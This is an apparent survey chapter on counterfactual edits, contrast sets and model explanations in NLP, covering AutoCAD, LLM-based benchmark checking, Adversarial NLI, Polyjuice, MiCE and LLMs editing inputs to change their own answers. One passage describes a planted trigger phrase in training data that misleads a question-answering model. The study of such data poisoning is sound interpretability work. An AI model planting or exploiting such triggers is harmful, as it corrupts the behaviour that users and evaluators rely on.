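If a model writes the edits, someone or something has to check their labels. The cheapest option is to use another classifier. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used one in *AutoCAD*, both to choose which words to edit and to check the new labels. They trained RoBERTa on the original examples and used it to find the words that most influenced its prediction. They then blanked out those words and had T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text, replace them to suit a new label. In one example, the hypothesis was "The men riding together", and the premise changed from men riding bicycles in a line to men sitting in a crowded cafe.

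T5 tends to put back the original words, whatever label it is given. Wen and colleagues penalized it during training for doing this when given the wrong label. The penalty raised the share of edits that changed the label from 42% to 69%. To remove the failures, they kept only the edits for which RoBERTa predicted the intended label.

With SNLI as the starting point, training on the filtered data raised BERT's average accuracy on six other NLI tests from 60.4% to 68.4%. Human-written edits raised it to 65.4%, but they covered only a small subset of the 20,000 examples, while AutoCAD made an edit for each one.

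Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 edited reviews have the wrong label, and that a classifier is right about 90% of reviews, whether or not their labels are correct. Its predictions will match 855 of the 950 correct labels and 5 of the 50 wrong ones. The filter keeps only those 860 reviews, which removes 45 of the 50 wrong labels but also discards 95 correctly labeled reviews that the classifier gets wrong and that could have corrected it.

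An example from Wen and colleagues shows the kind of pair that filtering could wrongly remove. The premise says that a cook is smiling away from the camera, and the hypothesis is "A woman not paying attention to the camera". BERT, trained on the original data, labeled the pair a contradiction, apparently because of the word "not". If the filtering classifier relied on the same shortcut, it would reject such a pair when the intended label was entailment, and the training data would lose a counterexample to the shortcut.

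Wen and colleagues used their edits only for training. The filtered set would be useless as a test of the classifier that did the filtering, because that classifier would score 100% by construction. Other models would also score too high to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the classifier.

### Language models as checkers of grammar tests

A large language model makes a better checker than RoBERTa, but it may still make some of the same mistakes as the models under test. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) measured this on grammatical minimal pairs. Each pair has one sentence meant to be acceptable and one meant to be unacceptable, and a model gets the pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Native speakers don't always agree with the intended label, so test builders usually have people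 check the pairs.

Tang and Qu used two datasets that include each judge's response. One has 348 English pairs with about 20 judges per pair, and the other has 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 judges per pair. They called a label unsupported if half or fewer of the judges chose the intended sentence, and found 19 such labels in English and 112 in French. These pairs aren't necessarily mistakes, since speakers of different dialects may disagree.

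Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked the pairs in two ways. Each model chose the better sentence in every pair, and a pair was flagged if the model chose the unintended sentence. Each model also rated every sentence on its own from 1 to 5, and a pair was flagged if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating. To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu repeatedly shuffled the human judges, treated the first one, three or five as a panel of checkers, and scored panels and models against the remaining judges.

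They also preregistered the study, fixing the measures and the criteria for success before they had any checker outputs, and again before they scored any of the tested models. This kept them from choosing the comparison that looked best afterward. The results for English were:

| Checker | Agreement with the human majority | Unsupported labels found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| One human judge | 0.869 | 0.47 |
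| Three human judges | 0.919 | 0.46 |
| Five human judges | 0.934 | 0.44 |
| Language models, choosing | 0.937–0.953 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Language models, rating | 0.812–0.901 | 0.38–0.52 |

When choosing between sentences, the models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but found far fewer of the doubtful labels than one person did. Agreement is a poor measure here because most labels are fine. A checker that approved every pair would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of them and find no doubtful labels. When the models rated the sentences separately, they found more doubtful labels but also raised many false alarms.

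The estimates are rough because only 19 English labels were unsupported. The preregistered test was whether the best model was worse than three judges at finding them. It was, but the margin of error for the difference included zero, and Tang and Qu recorded the result as a "weak pass". The gap was smaller on the French pairs, where the choosing models found 38–46% of unsupported labels and one judge found 50%.

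Second, they asked whether the false alarms matter. They ran ten open language models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, on all the pairs, but analyzed only the pairs whose label most people supported. Using Gemini's ratings as the main filter, they found that the tested models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Scores were also lower on flagged pairs for all 70 combinations of tested model and checker.

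Some sentences may be hard for everyone, so Tang and Qu also looked at the valid pairs that a single human judge had flagged. Those pairs were also harder for the tested models, by 13.7 points, but the gap was larger for the pairs flagged by each language-model checker. The difference between checkers and panels of three human judges was clear for most of the checkers that chose between sentences, but not for those that rated them.

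Deleting the flagged pairs therefore makes the test easier. On the French data, Gemini's filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had unsupported labels. Every tested model scored higher on the remaining pairs than on a version filtered by people, by an average of 3.4 points. The order of the models barely changed, so the filter mainly undermines claims about how close models are to mastering the grammar.

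In one of the removable pairs, 92% of judges preferred a sentence with the French word "copinages" to one with the English loanword "plugs". Six of the seven checkers flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right. The study shows that the checkers' mistakes coincide with those of the tested models, but not why. A likely reason is that both learned from similar text, in which some words that Quebec speakers prefer are rare.

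Tang and Qu then repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs, with the prompts, filter and criteria fixed in advance. The flagged valid pairs were again harder for the tested models, by 13.4 points. Other results were weaker. Only one of seven language-model checkers produced clearly worse flags than a single person, and filtering by Gemini gave the same average score as filtering by people. The comparison with people is less direct because the Dutch judges had rated single sentences rather than choosing between two.

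Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. This would save valid pairs that the model flagged, but it would not find doubtful pairs that the model approved. To find those, someone also has to check a sample of the approved pairs.

### Keeping the items that a model fails

Test builders have more often used a model to shape a test in the opposite direction, through adversarial data collection. People write items until a model gets one wrong, and the failures become the test. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a target label. Each worker wrote a hypothesis and saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked the labels of the items the model got wrong, and the test sets contain only items that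 passed this check.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, using BERT as the model in the loop for the first and versions of RoBERTa for the second and third. The table shows the two models' accuracy after training on the same SNLI and MultiNLI data. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | MultiNLI | Round 1, collected against BERT | Round 2, collected against RoBERTa | Round 3, collected against RoBERTa |
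|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

BERT scored zero by design, because it was the model the workers had to fool. It had given the intended answer to about 70% of all the hypotheses they wrote. In the later rounds, RoBERTa scored below BERT, although it is the stronger model on ordinary data. The RoBERTa in this table had less training than the versions the workers faced, so the workers evidently found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models.

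The invented reviews from the filtering example show how both ways of selecting items distort a score. The last column is for a second model that is also right 90% of the time but makes errors unrelated to the first model's.

| Reviews kept | Number | Wrong labels | Selecting model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 86% | 86% |
| Selecting model agrees with the label | 860 | 0.6% | 100% | 90% |
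| Selecting model disagrees | 140 | 32% | 0% | 64% |
| Selecting model disagrees, and people have removed wrong labels | 95 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Both models judge 90% of reviews correctly, but their scores on the human-checked set of failures differ by 90 points. Real models share some errors, so the second model's score would usually be closer to the first's. Agreement-based selection would then raise the second model's score, as with the models Tang and Qu tested, and failure-based selection would lower it.

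Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial collection partly because a new model can top the rankings by making different errors from the model in the loop, even if it makes just as many. They add that the method removes items the model in the loop already gets right. If that model handles negation well, few negation items will remain, and a later model that handles negation badly will score only slightly lower for it.

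The third row of the table also has a real counterpart. Phang and colleagues tested a method that adds no new items to an existing test and only removes the ones that are easy for a chosen model. Human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate share of the remaining items. When MultiNLI was filtered with the strongest of the 18 models in the study, no model scored above 45% on what was left. The scores were so close that a few items could change the ranking, which also depended on which model had done the filtering. Nie and colleagues' human check protects against plainly wrong labels, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a model whose errors differ from those of the model used to select the items.

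As an alternative, Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each competing system. Every system would face items aimed at its own weaknesses. Nie and colleagues recorded a rough version of this measure. Workers averaged 3.4 tries per passage against BERT and 6.4 against RoBERTa in the next round, although part of the increase may come from raising the limit from five tries to ten.

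## Why a dataset made without a model cannot explain one

The first round of Adversarial NLI kept only items that BERT got wrong, so readers can learn something about BERT from those items. Gardner and colleagues ruled out this kind of selection to keep their contrast sets fair to every model, so their items hold no information about any particular model. In their survey of explanation methods, first posted in 2021, Madsen and colleagues write that people generate contrast sets without using a model, so the sets cannot explain the model, although they matter for making models robust.

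Yet researchers run models on contrast sets and learn from the results. Whether a dataset made without a model can help explain one depends on what counts as an explanation and on how much the model's answers add to the dataset.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

The survey uses a common definition of interpretability, the ability to explain a model to a person in understandable terms. An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

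They imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of mistakes. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

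The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI.

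A contrast set contains only texts and gold labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using gold labels to test whether an explanation is faithful. A wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one, and gold labels bring in people's views of what the model ought to do.

Madsen and colleagues describe a similar problem with written explanations. For a method called CAGE, crowd workers wrote reasons for the answers to common-sense questions, and researchers trained a language model to produce similar ones. The workers knew nothing about how any model reached its answers, so the language model could learn only how people justify an answer. It produced nearly identical explanations whether or not it received the answer it was supposed to explain.

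### The argument in steps

The case against contrast sets as explanations has three steps:

1. An explanation of a model must be able to differ when the model differs.
2. The texts, the gold labels and the writers' choices determine a contrast set, and none of these depends on the model under test.
3. The set is therefore the same for every model, so it carries no information about any one of them.

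An experiment on image classifiers supports the first step. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, which destroys everything it has learned, and produced the highlights again. Some methods gave very different highlights, but Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same ones as before. Highlights that barely change when the weights are randomized can't help anyone find out what the trained classifier has learned.

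Some of the highlights also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier. The outlines can coincide with what appears relevant to the classifier's prediction, because objects have edges. Similarly, a contrast set marks the changes that matter to the correct answer, and a good model may well respond to them, but the set would be identical if someone had scrambled every weight in the model.

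The first step requires only that an explanation be *able* to differ between models. Two models that reason in the same way should get the same explanation. Passing this test doesn't make an explanation faithful, since it could change with every model and be wrong each time.

The second step follows from Gardner and colleagues' definition of a contrast set, which involves no model. Madsen and colleagues make a similar observation about Anchors, a method that searches a text for a few words sufficient to keep a model's prediction the same in most other texts containing them. If the method checked the gold labels of those other texts instead of the model's predictions, the model would have no effect on the result.

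The 2020 contrast sets might slightly reflect the models their writers already knew, but not any later model.

A dataset can suggest what a model has learned. If "horror" goes with negative reviews in the training data, a model trained on those reviews may well have picked up the link. But this is a guess about all models trained on the data, and it can be wrong about a particular one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example in which such a guess is certainly wrong. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. They then used two methods to divide the credit for its predictions among the features. The first ignored correlations between features and gave body mass index no credit. The second took them into account and gave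 body mass index some credit, although the model had never received it.

Chen and colleagues call the first kind of result true to the model and the second true to the data. They recommend the first for someone refused a loan and the second for questions about the world, such as which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. In their experiment on loan data, changing the features ranked highest in the first kind of result lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest in the second. Contrast sets can likewise be informative about a task without being informative about a model.

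### Whose decision boundary

Some of the confusion comes from a phrase in the abstract of Gardner and colleagues, which promises "a local view of a model's decision boundary". This sounds as if the set itself shows how a model divides up the inputs. In a footnote to their definition, however, they explain that they mean the true boundary, not a model's. If *f*(*x*′) is the model's prediction for an input *x*′, the model's own boundary around a pivot *x* has that prediction in place of the gold label:

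{(x′, f(x′)) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

A contrast set samples the true boundary. Running a model on the same texts samples the model's boundary at those inputs, and contrast consistency measures how often the two samples match. The abstract's phrase is therefore accurate only after someone has run the model.

### How much the answers add

The best objection to this argument is that researchers don't just read a contrast set. They run a model on it and learn something about that model. This is correct, and in a small enough case we can count exactly how much they learn.

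One negative film review used by Gardner and colleagues calls the gags "copious" and complains that the film fails to connect with its audience. The positive, edited version calls the gags "hilarious" and says the film creates a deep connection. Both versions mention offbeat humour. Suppose a model detects only three yes-or-no features of a review: whether the gags are hilarious, whether the film connects with its audience, and whether there is offbeat humour.

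There are then 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A rule for classifying reviews assigns "positive" or "negative" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Someone who has only the contrast set cannot exclude any of these rules, because the gold labels don't restrict what the model does.

Now suppose the set contains four reviews: the original, the edited version, and a copy of each without the offbeat humour. The model's answers give its output for four of the eight inputs. Each of the other four could get either label, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the answers. Here are two of the 16 for a model that gets all four reviews right.

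| Hilarious gags | Connects with audience | Offbeat humour | In the contrast set? | Rule A: go by the gags | Rule B: go by the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes (original) | Negative | Negative |
| No | No | No | Yes | Negative | Negative |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (edited) | Positive | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Positive | Positive |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Positive | Negative |
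| Yes | No | No | No | Positive | Negative |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Negative | Positive |
| No | Yes | No | No | Negative | Positive |

The two rules both have perfect contrast consistency, even though they use different evidence and disagree on every review outside the set. Of the remaining 14 rules, one requires both good gags and a connection, and another accepts either.

How much a reader learns also depends on how the researcher reports the result:

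| What the reader knows | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| The contrast set only | 256 |
| The model was not consistent | 240 |
| The model got exactly three of the four right | 64 |
| The model was consistent | 16 |
| The model's answer to each review, right or wrong | 16 |

A consistency score therefore provides very little information about a model that fails, but that model's individual answers are as informative as a good model's.

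Counting rules treats them all as equally likely, which they are not. A preference for simple rules would remove many of the 16, but it would not separate A from B, which are equally simple. Testing the model on a review chosen because A and B disagree about it, one with hilarious gags and no connection, would rule out one of the two and leave eight rules in all. Real reviews have far more than three features, however. With 20 yes-or-no features there would be more than a million possible inputs, and a typical contrast set covers only a few of them.

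In practice, models that score alike on one test do differ on others. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the same BERT model on MultiNLI 100 times. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI items. They then tested the versions on HANS, a set of NLI items designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. Some of these items swap the subject and object, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these items, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Unlike rules A and B, which agree on the whole contrast set, the versions may have disagreed on some ordinary items, but their ordinary scores did not reveal how much they differed on the swaps.

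### Knowing every answer

If a researcher could run the model on all eight inputs, only one rule would remain, but this might not settle how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether this assumption is valid.

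Two models can give the same answer for every review but use different intermediate steps. For example, a rule might call a review positive if it mentions either hilarious gags or a connection with the audience, but not both. One model could check that the review mentions at least one and then rule out the case where it mentions both. Another could check for gags without a connection, check for a connection without gags, and call the review positive if either check succeeds.

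Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that compute this either-but-not-both function, known as XOR. They counted 56 distinct ways to build it from simple logical operations, up to a fixed level of complexity. They then searched one small trained network for every part that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85. On average, each part had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps that fitted its internal activity. Although the researchers knew all the network's answers and weights, the usual criteria allowed more than 45,000 accounts of how it worked, most of them incompatible with each other.

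The number grew with the size of the network and shrank when the network had to learn several functions at once. These networks were tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. They also note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and a given kind of input. By that standard, a model's answers on a well-chosen contrast set can support a rough explanation, but the contrast set alone can't, because it would support the same explanation for every model.

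### Several changes in one edit

The example with the gags simplifies the edited review, whose writer made at least four changes. The director's effort goes from adding up to very little to coming to fruition, the premise from "promising" to "perfect", and the gags from "copious" to "hilarious". The film, which "fails miserably" to connect in the original, connects deeply in the edited version.

Suppose a model labels the original negative and the edited version positive. Any one of the four changes might have been enough to change the label, or it might have taken several. Each change can be present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 versions of the review, and the contrast set contains only two. To find out which changes mattered, we have to run the model on some of the other 14.

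Many of those 14 would make poor test items. For example, a review that praises a perfect premise and hilarious gags but says the film fails miserably to connect has no obvious gold label. Someone studying the model doesn't need a gold label, only the model's predictions. The mixed reviews that a test writer would avoid are the ones that distinguish between the possible reasons for the model's answer.

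Smaller edits reduce the problem but do not remove it. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that even a one-word edit changes the wording as well as the concept the word stands for. They found that a model changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence.

### Three claims about a model

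Researchers draw conclusions of different strength from edited examples, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the contrast set provides |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails here | A reliable gold label and the model's prediction | The text and the gold label |
| The model is sensitive to this edit | Its predictions before and after the edit, and after harmless rewordings of similar size | The original and edited texts |
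| The model decides for this reason | Its predictions on inputs where rival reasons lead to different answers, and preferably evidence from inside the model | At most, some of the inputs |

Only the first claim needs a gold label, the part of a contrast set that takes the most care to get right. The second claim is about the model alone. A model can be sensitive to an edit and still answer both versions correctly, or it can change its answer from one wrong label to another if there are more than two labels.

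The parser that Gardner and colleagues tested made exactly one error in each of 114 pairs. These errors suggest that the unchanged words decided the attachment. The pairs don't show which of those words did so, because the writers left all of them in place. To find out, a researcher would also have to change "demanded" or "talks" and see whether the attachment changes.

HANS is closer to the third claim. It targets three shortcuts, in which a model might answer "entailment" because the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, because it contains them as an unbroken stretch, or because that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit. On items where these shortcuts give the wrong answer, Madsen and colleagues report that BERT scored 17%, 5% and 17%, compared with 83% on MultiNLI. They comment that averaging the three scores would only measure robustness, whereas separate scores show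 where the model fails.

The separate scores are strong evidence that BERT uses some shortcut of this kind, but they are not enough to identify which one. A hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise also has all its words in the premise, so a model that relied only on shared words would fail on all three types of item. As with the gags and the connection, the possible reasons occur together in the test. Measuring how much a model relies on a particular feature takes further experiments designed for that purpose.

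### What "by themselves" means

HANS, like a contrast set, consists of texts and gold labels. Yet Madsen and colleagues use it as an example of how testing a model's behavior can help explain the model. Their statement that contrast sets cannot explain a model is therefore too strong if it covers every use of such sets, but correct if we add "by themselves". The explanation of BERT comes from its pattern of errors on the HANS texts. To explain another model, a researcher can reuse the texts but has to measure that model's errors.

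Madsen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Polyjuice, which generates varied edits. It does so without using the model, so the edits alone cannot explain the model. If someone runs the model on them and keeps those that change its prediction the most, the selection depends on the model and can serve as an explanation. Madsen and colleagues still doubt that this explanation is faithful, because it uses the model only to filter edits that were already written. Other methods use the model to guide the search for an edit from the start.

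### Two purposes for one method

The survey also warns against using both robustness and interpretability to justify the same method, because this often leads to explanations that aren't faithful. A robustness researcher wants edits that change the gold label, whatever the model does, while an explanation has to follow the model's behavior. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Truth or Twist?*, reserving edits that flip the prediction for explanation and edits that flip the gold label for training data.

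Madsen and colleagues require a counterfactual explanation to change both the gold label and the prediction. This requirement is awkward when the prediction is wrong. The imagined model in their survey wrongly labels "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" positive. With only two labels, an edit that changes both must produce a second mistake, a positive review that the model calls negative. Deleting "handsome but" might be more revealing. If the prediction then became negative, we would have reason to think that "handsome" had misled the model. But the gold label would still be negative, so under their definition the edit would not count as a counterfactual explanation.

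Confusing the two purposes also causes trouble for people who only want training data. They need to know whether an edit has changed the gold label, and they often use a model to check. Wang and colleagues compared 15 of these judge models with human readers on edits of news stories, film reviews and SNLI pairs. Even the best judge's estimate of the share of labels that had changed differed from the readers' by almost 23 percentage points on average.

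## Searching for edits that change a model's answer

A contrast set alone can't explain a model, so researchers who want an explanation look for edits that change that model's prediction. Their methods use the model at different stages. Polyjuice generates edits without the model, then uses the model's predictions to select some of them. MiCE uses the model throughout the search. More recently, researchers have asked language models to write edits that would change their own answers.

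### The nearest input with a different prediction

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from work on automated decisions about people, such as loans. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggested telling a rejected applicant that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have granted it at £45,000 (*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). The applicant learns what would have changed the decision without needing to understand the model.

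Write f(x) for the model's prediction for an input *x*, *c* for some other prediction, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. The ideal counterfactual explanation is the input x′ that has

the smallest d(x, x′) such that f(x′) = c.

The definition of a contrast set has gold labels and no model. This one has a model and no gold labels.

To find x′, Wachter and colleagues treat the prediction as a number and minimize

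λ(f(x′) − c)² + d(x, x′),

raising λ until the prediction is close enough to *c*. This is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

The result depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. Networks trained on these data are known to be biased against Black students. For one Black student with a below-average prediction, they searched for the nearest input with an average prediction.

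| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Nearest input, plain squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Nearest input, differences scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |

A grade average of 5.3 is off the usual four-point scale. The search returned it because one grade point counted the same as one exam point, although exam scores vary far more. The researchers also had to restrict race to its two coded values, 0 and 1, because the unrestricted search had returned −0.3. They recommend dividing each feature's absolute difference by a measure of that feature's spread and adding up the results as the default distance, because this tends to change only a few features.

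Text is harder to search than three numbers. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 7 million ways to replace one word of a 230-word review and about 24 trillion ways to replace two. Most of the results would be nonsense. Practical methods therefore use a language model to propose readable edits, and they find a small edit that may not be the smallest.

### Polyjuice: edits first, model later

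Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built Polyjuice by training OpenAI's GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Many came from existing datasets, including most of Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets and the film reviews that crowd workers had rewritten for Kaushik and colleagues. Each pair had a control code naming one of eight types of change, such as "negation", "insert" or "shuffle". Given "It is great for kids" and the code for negation, Polyjuice can write "It is not great for children". A user can also put blanks in the sentence to choose where it changes.

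The same pool of edits can be used to build contrast sets or explanations. Wu and colleagues had crowd workers label the edits, and built contrast sets from those whose gold label differed from the original's. A sentiment classifier scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.9% on these edits. For explanations, they selected edits by the model's predictions instead.

Madsen and colleagues describe this selection as keeping the edits that change the prediction most. The actual filter looks for surprises, which can also be edits that change the prediction very little. It starts from SHAP, a method that scores each word's importance by hiding words and measuring how the prediction changes. Suppose a word *t* has the score s(t), and *n* of the edits change that word. The filter computes the word's average effect as

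D(t) = (s(t) + Σ w(x′) · |p(x) − p(x′)|) / (n + 1),

where the sum runs over those *n* edits, *p* is the model's predicted probability, and w(x′) is 1 divided by the number of words the edit changes. Including s(t) in the average reduces the influence of a single extreme edit. The surprise is D(t) − s(t). The filter finds the word with the largest positive surprise and the word with the largest negative one, then picks an extreme edit of each.

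In one example from Wu and colleagues, a classifier decides whether two questions ask the same thing. It was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" asks the same thing as "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that "friend" has a score of 0.05 and that two edits that change only this word shift the probability by 0.90 and 0.60. Then D = (0.05 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.52, and the surprise is 0.52 − 0.05 = 0.47. If "depression" has a score of 0.28 and two edits that change only that word shift the probability by just 0.02 each, D is 0.11 and the surprise is −0.17.

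In the real example, changing "friend" to "woman" in the second question made the classifier treat the questions as different, even though "friend" had a low score. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" left the answer the same, even though the replaced words had a high score. The second edit isn't a counterfactual explanation, since the prediction did not change, but it still gives the user information that the scores don't.

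Wu and colleagues tested the selected edits on 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. The students saw a pair of questions, the classifier's answer and the SHAP scores, and could try up to ten edits of their own. They then predicted the classifier's answers on new edits. They were wrong 45% of the time on the edits chosen by the filter, which is little better than guessing. Two other graduate students wrote surprising edits by hand. Their edits also caused many errors, but they needed 1.5 to 2 hours to cover 20 examples.

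The edits evidently contained information that the participants lacked. But the filter had picked edits that contradicted scores the participants had just seen, so a high error rate was likely. The study did not test whether seeing the edits helped anyone predict the classifier's later answers, which would be better evidence that the edits explain the classifier. The filter could also select only from edits that GPT-2 wrote, so it could miss other revealing edits.

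### MiCE: the model guides the search

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses the model under study to decide where to edit and when to stop. A second model, a version of T5 called the editor, writes the new words.

Ross and colleagues first train the editor to write text that fits a given label. For each training text, they compute the gradient of the label's score, which measures how much a small change in each word's numerical representation would change the score. They blank out between 20% and 55% of the words, starting with those with the largest gradients, and train the editor to restore them from the remaining text and the label.

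The search for an edit then works as follows:

1. Blank out the words with the largest gradients and put the target label in front of the text.
2. Have the editor fill the blanks in 15 different ways. Do this at four levels of blanking, using binary search to find the lowest level that works.
3. Run the model on every candidate, and stop if one gets the target label.
4. Otherwise, keep the three candidates with the highest probability of the target label and edit those again, for at most three rounds.

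The search keeps several candidates between rounds, a method called beam search. The first round produces up to 60 candidates, and each later round produces up to 180. Searching for an edit to a film review takes about 15 seconds on average.

One review in the tests praises a film set in the Second World War for its characters, its "outstanding acting abilities" and the way it ties its stories together, and ends with the rating "7/10". A RoBERTa classifier that gets 95.9% of film reviews right labels the review positive, so the target is "negative". The editor proposes fillings that suit a negative review, and the classifier scores them. The search returned an edit that changes only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier then predicts "negative" despite the praise.

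Ross and colleagues checked whether this was typical by looking at 902 edits that changed no more than 5% of a review. They compared how often the search removed each word with how often the word occurs. When the target was "negative", the search most disproportionately removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When it was "positive", "4/10" came first. They suggest that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating. The single edit supports only the weaker claim that a low rating can outweigh the praise in this review. If the classifier ignored the rest of the review, turning all the praise into criticism and leaving "7/10" in place should not change its answer.

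The table shows how often the search changed the prediction, followed by the average size of the edit. Size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, as a share of the original length.

| Editor | Film reviews | News topics | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with gradient-based blanks | 100%, size 17% | 99%, size 26% | 92%, size 33% |
| Trained with random blanks | 100%, size 26% | 97%, size 38% | 80%, size 44% |
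| No extra training | 99.5%, size 36% | 94%, size 42% | not tested |

Choosing the blanks by gradient rather than at random made the edits smaller on every task. Ross and colleagues used random blanks only to train the editor, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the gradients help during the search.

The flip rate is a poor measure of the quality of the edits, because a search through hundreds of candidates will nearly always find one that changes the prediction. Even an editor that received no labels in training or in the search changed the prediction for 99.4% of film reviews, with edits amounting to 37% of the text.

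MiCE also does not always find the smallest edit that changes the prediction. Ross and colleagues took 76 film reviews from Gardner and colleagues' contrast set for which the human edit also changed this classifier's prediction. On average, the human edits changed 14.9% of the review and the MiCE edits 17.9%, so for at least some reviews the human edit was smaller.

MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the humans had changed. Two crowd workers rewriting the same film review for Kaushik and colleagues also mostly changed different words, so the low overlap doesn't show that the classifier relies on different words than people do.

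Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on a model with a known flaw. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and in 10% of the training examples they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer. The flawed model scored 84% on ordinary test questions, the same as a normal one, but 17.2% of the MiCE edits for it contained the planted phrase. One question asked how many of a man's four children went to a certain university, and the passage said that all of them did. The edit added "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks", and the model's answer changed from "All" to "Three".

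Methods that highlight important words could not have found this flaw, because the phrase was not in the original passage. But the 17.2% may overstate how well MiCE detects the flaw. Ross and colleagues normally train the editor on the same data as the model, and an editor trained on the altered data could learn to write the phrase itself. Using the same editor on the normal model would show how often that happens.

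### Asking a model to change its own answer

A large language model can write edits as well as classify text, so a user can ask it for an edit that would change its answer. This needs no gradients or separate editor. The edit is the model's prediction about its own behavior, and the user can check it by giving the model the edited text in a new conversation.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models to edit inputs from six datasets so that the models' own answers would change. One problem given to Llama 3.1 70B was about a box of sweets. Someone pours in jelly beans until the box weighs 2 pounds, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total weight. The model correctly answered 16. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would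 be 25, and it changed the first weight to 3 pounds.

The correct answer to the revised problem is (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22. In a new conversation, the model answered 26. The edit therefore failed as a counterfactual explanation, but not because the correct answer is 22. If the model had answered 25, the edit would have been a true account of its behavior and the model would simply have been bad at arithmetic. (A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have made 25 the correct answer.)

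The table shows how often the four largest models gave the intended answer after the edits. In each cell, the first figure is for a new conversation and the second is for the same conversation, where the model can still see its first answer and the request for an edit.

| Model | Film-review sentences | NLI | Predicting income | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94%, 86% | 87%, 69% | 67%, 99% | 13%, 61% |
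| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92%, 54% | 72%, 95% | 34%, 50% | 3%, 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99%, 99% | 23%, 29% | 100%, 100% | 6%, 85% |
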